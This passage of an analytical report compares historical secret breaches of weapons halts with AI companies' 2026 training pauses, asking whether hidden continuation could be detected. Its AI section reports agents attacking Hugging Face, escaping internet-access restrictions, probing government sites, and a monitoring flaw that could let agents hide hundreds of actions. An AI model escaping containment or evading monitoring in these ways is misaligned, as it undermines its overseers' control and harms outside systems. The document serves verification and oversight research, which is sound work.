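A fixed rate also leaves out why people talk. At least four people knew about the shellfish toxin. Even at the highest rate, the formula gives only about a 0.5 percent chance that such a small group would expose it within five years. The secret came out when the CIA's director told his staff to report such things. The formula is also based on the assumption that one leak ends a secret, which isn't always true. Two years after the press reported the transfer of Poindexter's projects, Wyden was still trying to get officials to confirm it.

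### Whether staff would report a breach

Someone who discovers forbidden work must weigh the good that reporting it might do against the likely damage to their career. The law can reduce that damage, but often only if the person reports through approved channels. American intelligence staff are legally protected if they report to an inspector general or the intelligence committees of Congress, but not if they give classified documents to a reporter. The sources who told National Journal about Basketball and Topsail would not speak on the record because the projects' identities were classified.

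In AI companies, whistleblowers' legal protection depends partly on whether the pause is voluntary or required by law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects staff responsible for managing the risk of serious safety incidents when they report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the Act. Large developers must also give these staff a way to report anonymously inside the company. An engineer on a secret training run might not count as one of them. California also protects employees in general who report violations of the law, but a company that breaks a voluntary pause may not have broken any law. A statutory pause would therefore make it safer to report a breach, as well as adding penalties for the company.

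More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July 2026. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, but the letter suggests that a company planning to continue in secret could not assume that all its staff would approve.

Signing was voluntary, so the letter does not show what share of employees agree with it. Signing alongside a thousand others is also much less risky than accusing one's own employer. Staff who want a coordinated slowdown might report a breach to protect the agreement, but they might keep quiet if they believed a rival was already cheating.

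## What states did after announcing a halt

The largest known case of concealed continuation is the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, then expanded its programme in breach of it and kept this secret for 17 years, until a senior scientist defected in October 1989. Other governments have openly resumed a halted programme, or have stopped and largely stayed stopped. Comparing these cases is a rough test of whether the incentives described so far explain what governments do.

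### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928, but by the late 1960s its commanders were losing interest. *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (Smithson) attributes this to the growth of the Soviet nuclear arsenal. The United States renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and a treaty banning them was under discussion. A British draft provided for verification and limits on research. The American and Soviet negotiators who settled the final text deleted both provisions, according to a history of the Soviet programme published by CISSM (2013), a security research centre at the University of Maryland. When the Soviet government ratified the treaty in 1975, it declared that it had no biological weapons.

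By then the Soviet Union was building the largest biological weapons programme in history. Smithson estimates that the programme had 40 to 50 facilities and about 65,000 staff. Roughly 30,000 of them worked for Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to be civilian. Another 15,000 worked for a directorate of the defence ministry, and about 10,000 worked on weapons against crops and livestock.

Much of the pressure for this expansion came from scientists who wanted money for other research. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, traces it to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, the country's top political committee. Soviet biology had fallen far behind, and Ovchinnikov wanted funding for genetic engineering. He reportedly said that the party would not pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full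 support". The remark may be apocryphal, but nearly all the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and a colleague interviewed credited Ovchinnikov with persuading the leadership. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme and had to answer colleagues who thought it was useless, supported him.

One of the six factors Zilinskas lists behind the decision is that the leaders thought they could probably keep the programme secret. The Americans were destroying their stocks, so a hidden programme offered an advantage that no rival would try to match, which in Gan's terms is an unanswered breakout. But keeping the weapons secret also meant they could not deter anyone.

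The Soviet Union seems to have got little for its money. The genetically altered weapons were ready for production only around 1990, and everything in the stockpile was of the older kind. CISSM could not establish whom the armed forces meant to attack or when, and suggests that the programme may have been a weapons purchase "run amok". A government weighing breakout against compliance would probably have wanted a clearer use for the weapons. The scientists and the defence ministry gained money and influence whether or not the weapons were useful, so the difference between the government's interests and theirs explains this case at least as well as competition with the United States does.

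### Did Moscow believe that Washington was cheating?

Former weapons scientists who spoke to Zilinskas and his colleague said they had to attend briefings by the KGB, the Soviet security service. The briefers told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some of the audience thought this was a crude appeal to patriotism.

Zilinskas expects that senior Soviet intelligence officers had seen good evidence that the American programme was over. But military intelligence habitually exaggerated American strength to the General Staff, and officers with no information of their own could hardly dispute its claims. The Americans' openness did not help much either. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former weapons laboratories that were about to become cancer research centres. The conversion had barely started, and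 he complained that the visit was superficial.

American agencies had also encouraged Soviet suspicion. From about 1965 until mid-1971, they used double agents to mislead Soviet intelligence about American biological weapons. After the United States renounced these weapons in 1969, the false message was that a secret offensive programme continued. CISSM calls the operation "inconceivably stupid", but found no mention of it in the available Politburo papers or in accounts of the scientists' 1971 proposal, and no informant had heard of it. The deception could have frightened Soviet leaders into cheating, but nobody has shown that it did.

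Supporters of the Soviet programme had a strong incentive to repeat the claim that the Americans were cheating, whether or not they believed it. Without inspections, an official who doubted the claim had no independent finding to cite against it. Treaty inspections would have made cheating riskier for Moscow and this excuse for it harder to sustain.

### How the secret lasted, and how it came out

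In 1979 anthrax killed scores of people in Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military biological laboratory. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. As early as 1980, American analysts blamed weapons work, and some allied governments criticised them for it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Germ Lab Caused Epidemic in ’79* (1992). Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the analysts had been right.

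CISSM concludes that the Soviet Union cheated successfully for 18 years. The cheating was suspected during that time but not proven. Dybvik (1992) reported in *Russia Commits to End Biological Weapons Program* that a State Department spokesman said the United States had known of the violation "for many years". But the United States could not convince everyone else, and the treaty gave it no right to inspect the laboratories.

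Convincing evidence came when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain about 210 months after the Soviet Union signed the treaty. In Gan's main example, monitors can take no more than 31 months on average to detect a breakout if they are to deter it.

The length of the secret offers a check on Grimes's formula for leaks. If all 65,000 employees had known the truth throughout, even his lowest estimate of how often people talk would give a 98 percent chance of exposure within 17 years. But most had no official confirmation of what they were working on. At one institute with 4,200 staff, only 30 had the clearance that acknowledged an offensive purpose. If the same proportion applied everywhere, about 460 people knew, and the formula gives a 3 to 84 percent chance of exposure, a range too wide to be much help. The number who knew is also uncertain.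 Igor Domaradskij, one of the programme's leading scientists, thought anybody but an infant would have worked it out.

Smithson writes that many of those involved had moral objections to the work but feared extreme consequences if they left. They also had nobody to tell, since, as she points out, censors controlled the press, the parliament approved whatever the party proposed, and only a handful of trusted scientists could travel abroad.

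Soviet officials kept lying after Pasechnik's defection exposed them. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) includes internal papers that show how they reacted. In January 1990, as officials prepared for questions, the foreign ministry suggested exchanging some information with the Americans and saying that the Sverdlovsk outbreak was under investigation. The defence minister objected that this would contradict every previous Soviet denial, and the foreign ministry withdrew the wording the next day. Here the audience cost encouraged further deception, because telling the truth would have revealed that officials had lied before.

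The American and British ambassadors protested privately on 14 May 1990. The next day the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry sent the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, what Hoffman calls a very selective account of the programme. On 1 August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons." British and American experts first visited in January 1991 and left more suspicious than before.

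The two Western governments kept their protest quiet. CISSM suggests they did not want to weaken Gorbachev while he was losing control of the country. As Iklé had feared in 1961, they did not want to put their other dealings with the violator at risk.

By November 1986 the Politburo was already discussing biological weapons because negotiations on a chemical weapons treaty might bring foreign inspectors to Soviet sites. It set a timetable for destroying the stockpiles and the lines that filled the weapons, but the military and Biopreparat then obtained repeated extensions, and research continued. Smithson, drawing on former participants, reports that Gorbachev approved a billion-dollar plan for new weapons in 1987, while Hoffman considers Gorbachev's role before May 1990 unclear. Whatever his role, the threat of inspection affected weapons that an inspector would recognise more than research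 that looked medical.

Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme in April 1992. That September the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia confirmed their commitment to the treaty, and Russia promised access to its sites. An American official told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that Russia had to deal with "a 20-year Soviet violation" and dismissed the idea that Washington owed it a reciprocal gesture. But the arrangement provided for visits in both directions. According to CISSM, the Russian military used this to delay, by demanding access to American laboratories abroad and insisting on agreed definitions before anyone could see its own sites. The visits ended in the mid-1990s without outsiders having entered the main military institutes. Since 1999 Russia has again maintained that the offensive programme never existed, so outsiders cannot say how completely the 1992 halt was carried out.

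### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

In the autumn of 1958, the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a treaty in Geneva. They had no agreement on inspection, but apart from two Soviet explosions in the first days of November, all three kept to the halt for almost three years.

At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower announced that the United States considered itself free to resume nuclear testing but would give notice before doing so. The Soviet government said it would not resume unless the Western powers did. In July 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told his weapons scientists that tests would start again in the autumn. The physicist Andrei Sakharov objected, but Khrushchev overruled him. The government announced the decision on 30 August and resumed testing two days later. By early November it had carried out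 more than 50 tests, including the largest man-made explosion in history.

The government prepared to resume testing and then did so openly. It had little choice about announcing the resumption, because it wanted to test in the atmosphere, where other countries would have detected the tests within hours or days.

The Soviet Union's surprise resumption of testing in 1961 still gave it a lead. The United States managed an underground test within about two weeks but did not begin its own atmospheric series until April 1962. In March 1962, President Kennedy explained that a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing for experiments that might never take place. He said the government had looked into keeping its laboratories on standby and found it impossible, and that the country would never again offer a moratorium without inspection. The events of 1961 show that a party that prepares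 better can gain several months even when the other side can see it resume, an advantage that Gan's model leaves out.

From January 1960, during the moratorium, scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory in the United States secretly carried out 35 experiments to check that weapons would not explode by accident. The nuclear energy released in each was less than the energy of a pound of conventional explosive. Eisenhower approved the experiments after advisers concluded that they were not nuclear tests in the sense of the moratorium. The laboratory did not publish an account until 1987. The moratorium had no written definition of a test, so the work may have been permitted, but only the US government, which benefited from this interpretation, knew about it.

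### Iran after 2003

Iran halted two activities in 2003 but announced only one. The announced halt came in October, when Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend uranium enrichment, which can produce either reactor fuel or material for a bomb. The parties argued about what the suspension covered, and Iran ended it openly, starting to prepare uranium again in August 2005 and to enrich it in early 2006.

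At about the same time, Iran stopped a programme to design a nuclear weapon. It could not announce the halt because it denied the programme existed. In a November 2007 estimate, US intelligence agencies concluded with high confidence that Iran had halted the work in the autumn of 2003, mainly because of international scrutiny and pressure. An opposition group had revealed two undeclared nuclear sites in 2002, and American troops had invaded neighbouring Iraq a few months before the halt. The agencies had only moderate confidence that the work had not restarted by mid-2007.

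The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, gave a more qualified view in its final assessment of December 2015. It found that Iran had made a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 and that some relevant activities took place afterwards, but it had no credible indications of any after 2009. It also found that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of certain skills.

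These two findings are compatible because an organised programme ended but parts of it carried on for up to six years. The announced pause covered only enrichment, so the later studies did not break it, but they were hard to reconcile with Iran's promise under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to seek nuclear weapons.

The American estimate also excluded declared civilian enrichment from its definition of the weapons programme. Enrichment was the larger part of the effort and the harder part to replace, and it grew after 2006. Iran was building another enrichment plant near Qom, which it declared to the IAEA in September 2009, shortly before Western leaders revealed it. Exposure had made weapons design more dangerous to continue, while enrichment had a civilian purpose that Iran could defend in public. By expanding enrichment, Iran kept the option of a bomb without having to decide whether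 to build one. In March 2025, US intelligence chiefs still told Congress that Iran's supreme leader had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003.

### Taiwan's repeated promises

Taiwan began working towards nuclear weapons after China tested one in 1964. It signed and ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty but also built a research institute with close ties to the armed forces. From 1973, the institute ran a Canadian-supplied reactor well suited to making plutonium.

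In September 1976, American officials confronted Taiwan's government with evidence that it was trying to obtain the means to separate plutonium, and Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised that it would do no such work. Inspections raised new doubts, and in 1977 the United States made Taiwan shut the reactor for a time and give up related research. In 1978 the United States demanded further assurances over suspected enrichment work.

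The institute resumed its plutonium work in the 1980s. Its deputy director, Chang Hsien-yi, had been passing information to the CIA, and he left for the United States in January 1988. The US government then insisted that Taiwan close the reactor and dismantle the plutonium work, and Taiwan complied within months.

More than 11 years passed between Taiwan's first promise and the end of its nuclear weapons programme, but nobody has shown that forbidden work went on throughout. Taiwan's leaders may have wanted the ability to build a bomb quickly more than the bomb itself. They had more reason to want that ability from 1979, when the United States broke off diplomatic relations and gave notice that it would end its defence treaty with the island. Taiwan's government had made its promise under American pressure, and the promise was hard to keep when the government doubted that the United States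 would protect the island.

Taiwan and the Soviet Union each had an insider who exposed the work. Taiwan bought most of its weapons and reactor fuel from the United States and could not risk defying it, but the Soviet Union was able to deny everything for two more years.

### Seven months without some gene experiments

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked scientists worldwide to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They feared that bacteria might acquire antibiotic resistance or genes from tumour-causing viruses. No law required anyone to stop, and nobody inspected the laboratories. The moratorium lasted until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced it with graded safety precautions, which became US government guidelines in 1976. No breach during those seven months is known.

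University biologists had very little to gain from secretly breaking the pause. They advance by publishing, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have revealed the breach. The pause was also due to end with a conference, and it left most of the field free to continue. The only harm to each laboratory was a delay that its rivals shared. Few groups had mastered the technique, and they tended to know what the others were doing.

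Scientists complied less fully with the rules that followed. By 1977 several groups were racing to copy the insulin gene, which had obvious commercial value. A team at the University of California, San Francisco, used carrier DNA that the authorities had not yet certified. The researchers said they had misunderstood its status, destroyed the material and repeated the work with a certified carrier. The journal Science reported the episode that September. One case proves little, but it came when the potential rewards were larger and the restrictions had lasted longer.

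The moratorium's good record comes from scientists whose colleagues could see their work. According to Smithson, in 1975, the year of the Asilomar conference, a Soviet government council approved a proposal to genetically alter disease-causing organisms.

### South Africa gives up its bombs

South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret and had started on a seventh. F. W. de Klerk, who became president in September 1989, ordered an end to the programme, and engineers had dismantled the weapons by mid-1991. The country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty that July. De Klerk told parliament about the weapons only in March 1993, so the government concealed the halt as well as the programme.

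He then invited IAEA inspectors to visit any site they wished. The inspectors compared the enrichment plant's operating records with the uranium that remained, and found nothing to suggest that the government had kept a weapon or understated its stock. Officials had already destroyed many of the design documents, which protected the secrets from theft but made the programme's history harder to check. The weapons-grade uranium stayed in the country under inspection.

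South Africa's bombs had lost most of their value. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, Namibia was becoming independent, and the Soviet threat that the government had feared was fading. Giving up the weapons offered a way out of diplomatic isolation. Some observers also suspect that the white minority government did not want to leave them to its successor. None of these motives depended on a rival disarming too, so South Africa was in neither a prisoner's dilemma nor an assurance game. Because it no longer needed an arsenal, it lost little by opening its sites. In Iraq, by contrast, Saddam Hussein had feared that inspections would expose him to a coup.

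### The test moratoria of the 1990s

The Soviet Union announced another halt to nuclear tests in October 1991. France followed in April 1992, and the US Congress imposed a temporary halt that October, which President Clinton extended. Britain tested its weapons in Nevada, so the American halt stopped British tests too. France resumed testing in September 1995, three months after announcing that it would, and carried out six explosions before closing its Pacific test site. China announced a halt after its last test in July 1996.

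The treaty meant to make the halt permanent opened for signature in 1996 and has never entered into force. Even so, none of these five countries acknowledged another test for at least a quarter of a century after China's last one. In 2019 and 2020, American officials accused Russia of experiments that released small amounts of nuclear energy. Russia denied it, and no public evidence has settled the matter.

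The five had already carried out about 2,000 tests, so one more would have taught them relatively little. The American weapons laboratories received generous funding for computer simulation and for experiments without a nuclear explosion. Their scientists therefore kept their jobs and standing, and had less reason to resist the halt than the employees Kennedy had worried about. Monitoring had also improved. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes an international network of about 300 stations that pick up the sound waves and airborne particles from explosions.

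The halt was easy to monitor because a large explosion, which would be more useful than a small one, would be almost impossible to hide. Monitors might miss a very small explosion, but it would be of limited use to a country with so much experience.

### The cases compared

| Halt | What stopped | What continued | How it became known | After how long | Incentive that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
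| Soviet biological weapons, 1972 | Little before the late 1980s | Research, development and production | A defector | 17 years | Little risk of proof; scientists and ministries gained |
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Nearly all explosions | Preparation to resume; tiny American experiments | Soviet announcement; American report | At once; 27 years | A head start for whoever was ready first |
| Iran, 2003 | Organised weapons design; enrichment until 2006 | Some weapons studies until 2009 | Intelligence and IAEA inquiries | Up to 12 years | Keeping the option open under scrutiny |
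| Taiwan, 1976 | Plutonium work, for a time | Later plutonium work | Inspections; a CIA informant | Months; 11 years | Fear of China and of losing American protection |
| Gene experiments, 1974–75 | Selected experiments | Most genetic research | No known breach | – | Secret results earned no credit |
| South African bombs, 1989–91 | The whole weapons programme | Civilian nuclear work; storage of uranium | The president's speech | About 3 years | The weapons had lost their value |
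| Nuclear tests, 1990s | Large explosions | Simulation; disputed small experiments | Open programmes; American accusations | – | Little left to learn; large tests easy to detect |

The delay in the Iranian row ends at the IAEA's final assessment, although the agency had received some of the evidence years earlier. The delay in the Taiwanese row starts from the 1976 promise rather than from the start of the later plutonium work, whose date is less certain.

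### What a known breach cost

Discovering a violation did not always end the agreement. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) describes two Soviet violations of treaties with the United States. The Soviet Union developed a missile and encrypted test data in breach of a 1979 agreement on nuclear weapons, and built a radar at Krasnoyarsk in breach of the 1972 treaty on missile defences. The United States negotiated the 1987 ban on intermediate-range missiles while these disputes continued, although many Americans wanted to withdraw first. The Soviet Union dealt with the violations only in 1989.

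A government that expects its rival to protest but stay in the treaty, as the Americans did here, has less to fear from being caught than Gan's model assumes. But these violations did not give the Soviet Union a decisive advantage, and abandoning the treaties would have removed useful limits on other activities.

The Americans eventually found a way to penalise the Soviet Union for its radar violation. New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* quotes a warning to Moscow that it could have no new agreement on long-range nuclear weapons until it corrected the violation. The threat depended on the Soviet Union wanting another agreement, so it would have little effect on a state that expected its secret programme to make further bargaining unnecessary.

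### Why the cases do not give a rate

Seven cases are not enough to estimate how often governments cheat, and larger collections do not solve the problem. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* lists about 225 arms control agreements since 1713. To calculate a rate of cheating from that list, a researcher would need to know how many of the agreements a party secretly broke, using one definition of a breach for treaties that range from peace settlements to bans on whole classes of weapon.

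Nelson (2013), in *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control*, found little empirical information on whether such agreements work. She assembled just over 40 negotiations and agreements from 1945 to 2010 and examined, among other things, how long the agreements lasted. An agreement can last even while a party violates it. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, has lasted for half a century, although one of its founding members violated it for at least its first 17 years.

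Any count of violations leaves out cheating that nobody has discovered. A survey of the Biological Weapons Convention in 1978 would have found no proven Soviet violation, because the Sverdlovsk outbreak had not happened and Pasechnik had not yet defected. South Africa's bombs would be missing from the record if De Klerk had not disclosed them. Some halts that seem to have held may turn out to have been broken when more archives open.

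The choice of cases can also lead researchers to overestimate how often states cheat, because there is more to write about when a scandal has produced documents, defectors and angry officials than when everyone kept to a halt. The National Institute for Public Policy (2018) chose its cases of arms control violations partly because the breaches were "not in dispute". That makes sense for a study of how to respond to cheating, but such cases cannot show how common cheating is.

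Suppose, to use invented numbers, that governments announce 100 halts and secretly break 20, and that outsiders discover 10 of the breaches. Historians then write about nine of those 10 and nine of the 90 halts that appear to have held. A reader of the histories would conclude that governments cheat half the time, and an official counting proven breaches would say a tenth of the time, when the true figure is a fifth. Nobody knows the real numbers, so nobody can correct for either error.

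Counts that seem reassuring need the same caution. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* reports that the strongest widely used systems for monitoring nuclear agreements have had no known major failures and detected the few serious violations known to have been attempted. Their weaker predecessors missed some. This is good evidence that better monitoring finds more violations, but the record would not include a failure that stayed secret. Official lists of violations are also incomplete because each government mainly lists what its rivals did, as the United States did in its detailed reports on Soviet and Russian compliance.

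If Coe and Vaynman are right that states avoid agreements whose inspections they could not accept, then states mostly sign the easier ones. The record of those agreements would then make a halt in a contested technology look safer than it is.

### Where AI is different

A large AI data centre is easier to see than a Soviet biological weapons laboratory. Smithson notes that biological weapons sites show few outward signs and that even inspectors inside them struggle to tell military work from civilian. Data centres need a great deal of electricity and equipment, but seeing one does not reveal what its chips are doing, and a training run produces no signal like the shock wave of a nuclear test. The value of a breach also rises less reliably with its visibility than in nuclear testing, because a small experiment might produce a new algorithm that matters a great deal.

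An AI developer would also find it harder than South Africa did to prove that it had hidden nothing. Inspectors in South Africa could compare the remaining uranium with the amount the plant had produced. A trained AI model is a file, and a developer that deletes one copy cannot easily show that it has no others.

The delays in the table matter more when a technology can deliver a decisive advantage quickly. The Soviet programme went 17 years without convincing exposure and still produced no such advantage. Monitors who took 11 years to end a breach, as in Taiwan, would be too slow for a contest with a response window of 12 months or less, as in Gan's main example. A short project also gives its staff less time to quarrel, defect or change their minds, so leaks are less likely to expose it before it succeeds.

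Private ownership can make concealment harder as well as easier. The Soviet government employed the scientists, controlled the newspapers and guarded the border. An AI company in a democracy controls neither the press nor the border, and its employees can resign, talk to a reporter or join a competitor. It also has to explain its spending to investors and suppliers. A company that wanted to break a pause would have to keep these people quiet as well as its employees, with much weaker means than the Soviet government had.

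The biologists of 1974 needed to publish, and a forbidden result was of no use to them, which helped to enforce the moratorium on gene experiments. An AI company can use a better model internally, or sell access to a product that the model helped to build, without publishing how it made either. Its commercial ambitions could therefore encourage it to continue in secret during a pause.

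## What AI companies stopped, and what continued, in their pauses

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause, much as the biologists had in 1974. It called on them to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, for at least six months. The signatories wanted a public pause that outsiders could verify and all the main developers joined, and they asked governments to impose one if the developers did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but no laboratory paused.

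Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he criticised the letter and did not promise a pause. In May, Google said it was training Gemini. It later claimed that Gemini beat GPT-4 on most tests.

Elon Musk was among the signatories when the press reported the letter on 29 March. He had incorporated an AI company, X.AI Corp., in Nevada on 9 March, 13 days before the date on the letter. The company released its first model, Grok, in November. xAI's own tests found Grok weaker than GPT-4, so the halt proposed in the letter would have allowed xAI to build it. A limit set at the level of the leading model stops the leader from advancing while newcomers catch up, which gives newcomers a selfish reason to support it. The dates do not show that this was Musk's reason. Building Grok also broke no promise, because Musk had called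 for a general halt and had not announced one of his own.

### OpenAI's halts in the summer of 2026

In the 2026 halts, each developer stopped parts of its own work after its AI agents got out of control in testing, and none asked its rivals to stop in return.

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes what the company stopped afterwards. OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In RL, a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards success. OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run for longer.

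OpenAI continued smaller-scale training and evaluations during its pause, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products also continued. Some work on Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model, went on under new security rules, while much of it waited for safer computing environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to those environments first. This was a partial version of the pause in Gan's scenario that frees compute for safety research.

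OpenAI wrote that the halt caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring used about a fifth as much compute as the work it monitored. These are the company's own accounts, though it had little reason to exaggerate the delays to investors.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the large run, meant for future versions of Astra, restarted on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold. The post, dated 1 September, also said that OpenAI planned to release Astra soon.

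OpenAI wrote the requirements and decided when it had met them. It voluntarily told the White House that Astra's release would be late, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The evaluation group METR and the research group Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face, which is different from checking that training had stopped. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause as a company giving itself enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that outsiders had no assurance that OpenAI or Anthropic would allow enough time.

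The exemptions would also have made a breach hard to recognise. Someone who learned in mid-August that OpenAI was training a frontier model would have needed to know how much compute the run used to tell whether it was a permitted small run or the start of the forbidden large one.

### Anthropic's narrower pause

Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into real computer systems during outside tests. It then paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, adds that the company also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning (RL) environments, the sets of tasks and software in which models practise, for several weeks. By that date, the evaluations and most of the RL had resumed, but some high-risk environments remained paused pending staff review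 or a better automated monitor.

Anthropic, which in February had dropped its pledge to pause, chose the scope of this halt itself and left out lower-risk environments. Mills and Sabin (2026) wrote in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that both companies were pausing some training and releases but "neither is stopping". Anthropic released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, at about the same time. The forum post *Anthropic has some alignment problems* argues that the company had probably finished training it well before, so releasing it would not have conflicted with the pause. The post calls the halts substantial but far from the long, general stop that pause campaigners want.

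The scope of this pause depended on which environments counted as high-risk. Anthropic admitted that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Nobody has suggested that the reviewers did this to evade the pause, but it shows how forbidden work could continue through misjudgement, without anyone intending to hide it.

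Anthropic had also stopped some work in the spring. In April it froze all changes to its main RL environments for about a month, found problems in more than 10 percent of them, and repaired those before using them again. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. The company described the freeze in its August post, about four months after it began. If a month-long freeze can escape outsiders' notice, forbidden work of the same length can too.

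In the same post, Anthropic distinguished a company's own decisions to put safety before speed from an industry-wide slowdown. It said that such a slowdown should be "legible and verifiable", but did not claim that its own pause had met that standard.

### A broader halt with an unclear edge

OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run found a way round the restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run, then, in words quoted by NDTV Profit, paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. It would resume after confirming that the gap was closed and doing more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

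This gave outsiders a clearer condition for ending the pause than in August. The scope was less clear, because "with tool-use" could apply to all three activities or only to inference. If it applied only to inference, OpenAI had stopped all training of its most capable models. If it applied to all three, OpenAI could have continued pre-training, in which a model learns from a large body of data before it practises tasks with tools. When OpenAI later announced that it had resumed, it mentioned only RL and internal inference, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That is consistent with pre-training having continued but doesn't prove it. Because the wording was ambiguous, an employee who saw pre-training under way in late September could not have shown that it broke the pause.

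To meet the condition for ending the pause, OpenAI also had to do some work that looked like the work it had paused. It had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, and some of them reached the live internet. A monitor who saw agents running on OpenAI's research systems would have had to know their purpose to distinguish this activity from the paused work.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after what it called an 11-day pause, counted from the day it stopped the first run. The Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* dates the decision on the wider halt to Friday 25 September. If the wider halt began that day, most of the paused work stopped for about six days.

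*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October. For the previous 22 days, anyone relying on the September announcement would have thought training was still on hold. By OpenAI's account, it had met its condition for restarting, so the work was no longer forbidden and this was not concealed continuation. But outsiders learned of the restart three weeks late, so it was not open resumption either.

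In an agreed pause, such a delay would matter more, because it would take three weeks out of the rivals' response window.

On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported on a pilot review from earlier in the year, which had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since patched every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but neither the two groups nor any other outsider had verified this.

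### A release stopped without its research

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably stayed within the limits of its assigned tasks. OpenAI would reportedly still use the base model, the version before the further training that prepares it for users.

This had the opposite effect to an all-inference pause. Customers did not get the model, but OpenAI could keep learning from the work behind it. Shelving the release did not commit OpenAI to stopping research, so further work on the base model would not have gone against that decision. Anyone who thought development had stopped would have misread it.

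### How little outsiders could see

By the end of November 2026, there was no public evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic had done work that its pause forbade. But outsiders had few ways to find such evidence, and they often learned about the halts late.

| Halted work | Company's detailed account of the halt | Work resumed | Company's account of the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: RL on models meant for release | 18 August | After two weeks | 18 August |
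| OpenAI: largest RL run | 18 August | 28 August | 1 September |
| Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments | 31 August | Mostly by 31 August | 31 August |
| OpenAI: most capable models | 25 September | 1 October | 23 October |

The silence is only weak evidence that no forbidden work took place, judging by a formula that Grimes derived from exposed secrets. If 1,000 people at one company had known of such work in mid-August, the chance of exposure by the end of November would have been only about 6 percent, even at his highest leak rate. An outsider who initially put the probability of hidden work at 10 percent should still put it at about 9.5 percent after hearing nothing.

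Outside testers had seldom seen training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that until recently outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Such a test might show that a model was unexpectedly capable, but not when the company had trained it.

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company, could see more. Both companies promised in September to admit them, but the main arrangements came only after work had resumed. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a METR team employee-level access. Six METR staff received company computers, office space and tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish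 without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions.

This is an improvement, and METR might notice forbidden training if it happened now. The public would still have to rely on METR's conclusions, because Anthropic considers some compute and training information too commercially sensitive to publish. An outsider would need that kind of information to check whether a company had kept to a pause.

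Other evaluators are less independent. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports by firms new to the work (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*). The first embedded evaluator it named was Accenture, a consulting company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for this work and already runs a joint business group with it.

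OpenAI took longer and offered less. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, it named four organisations, each with a limited task:

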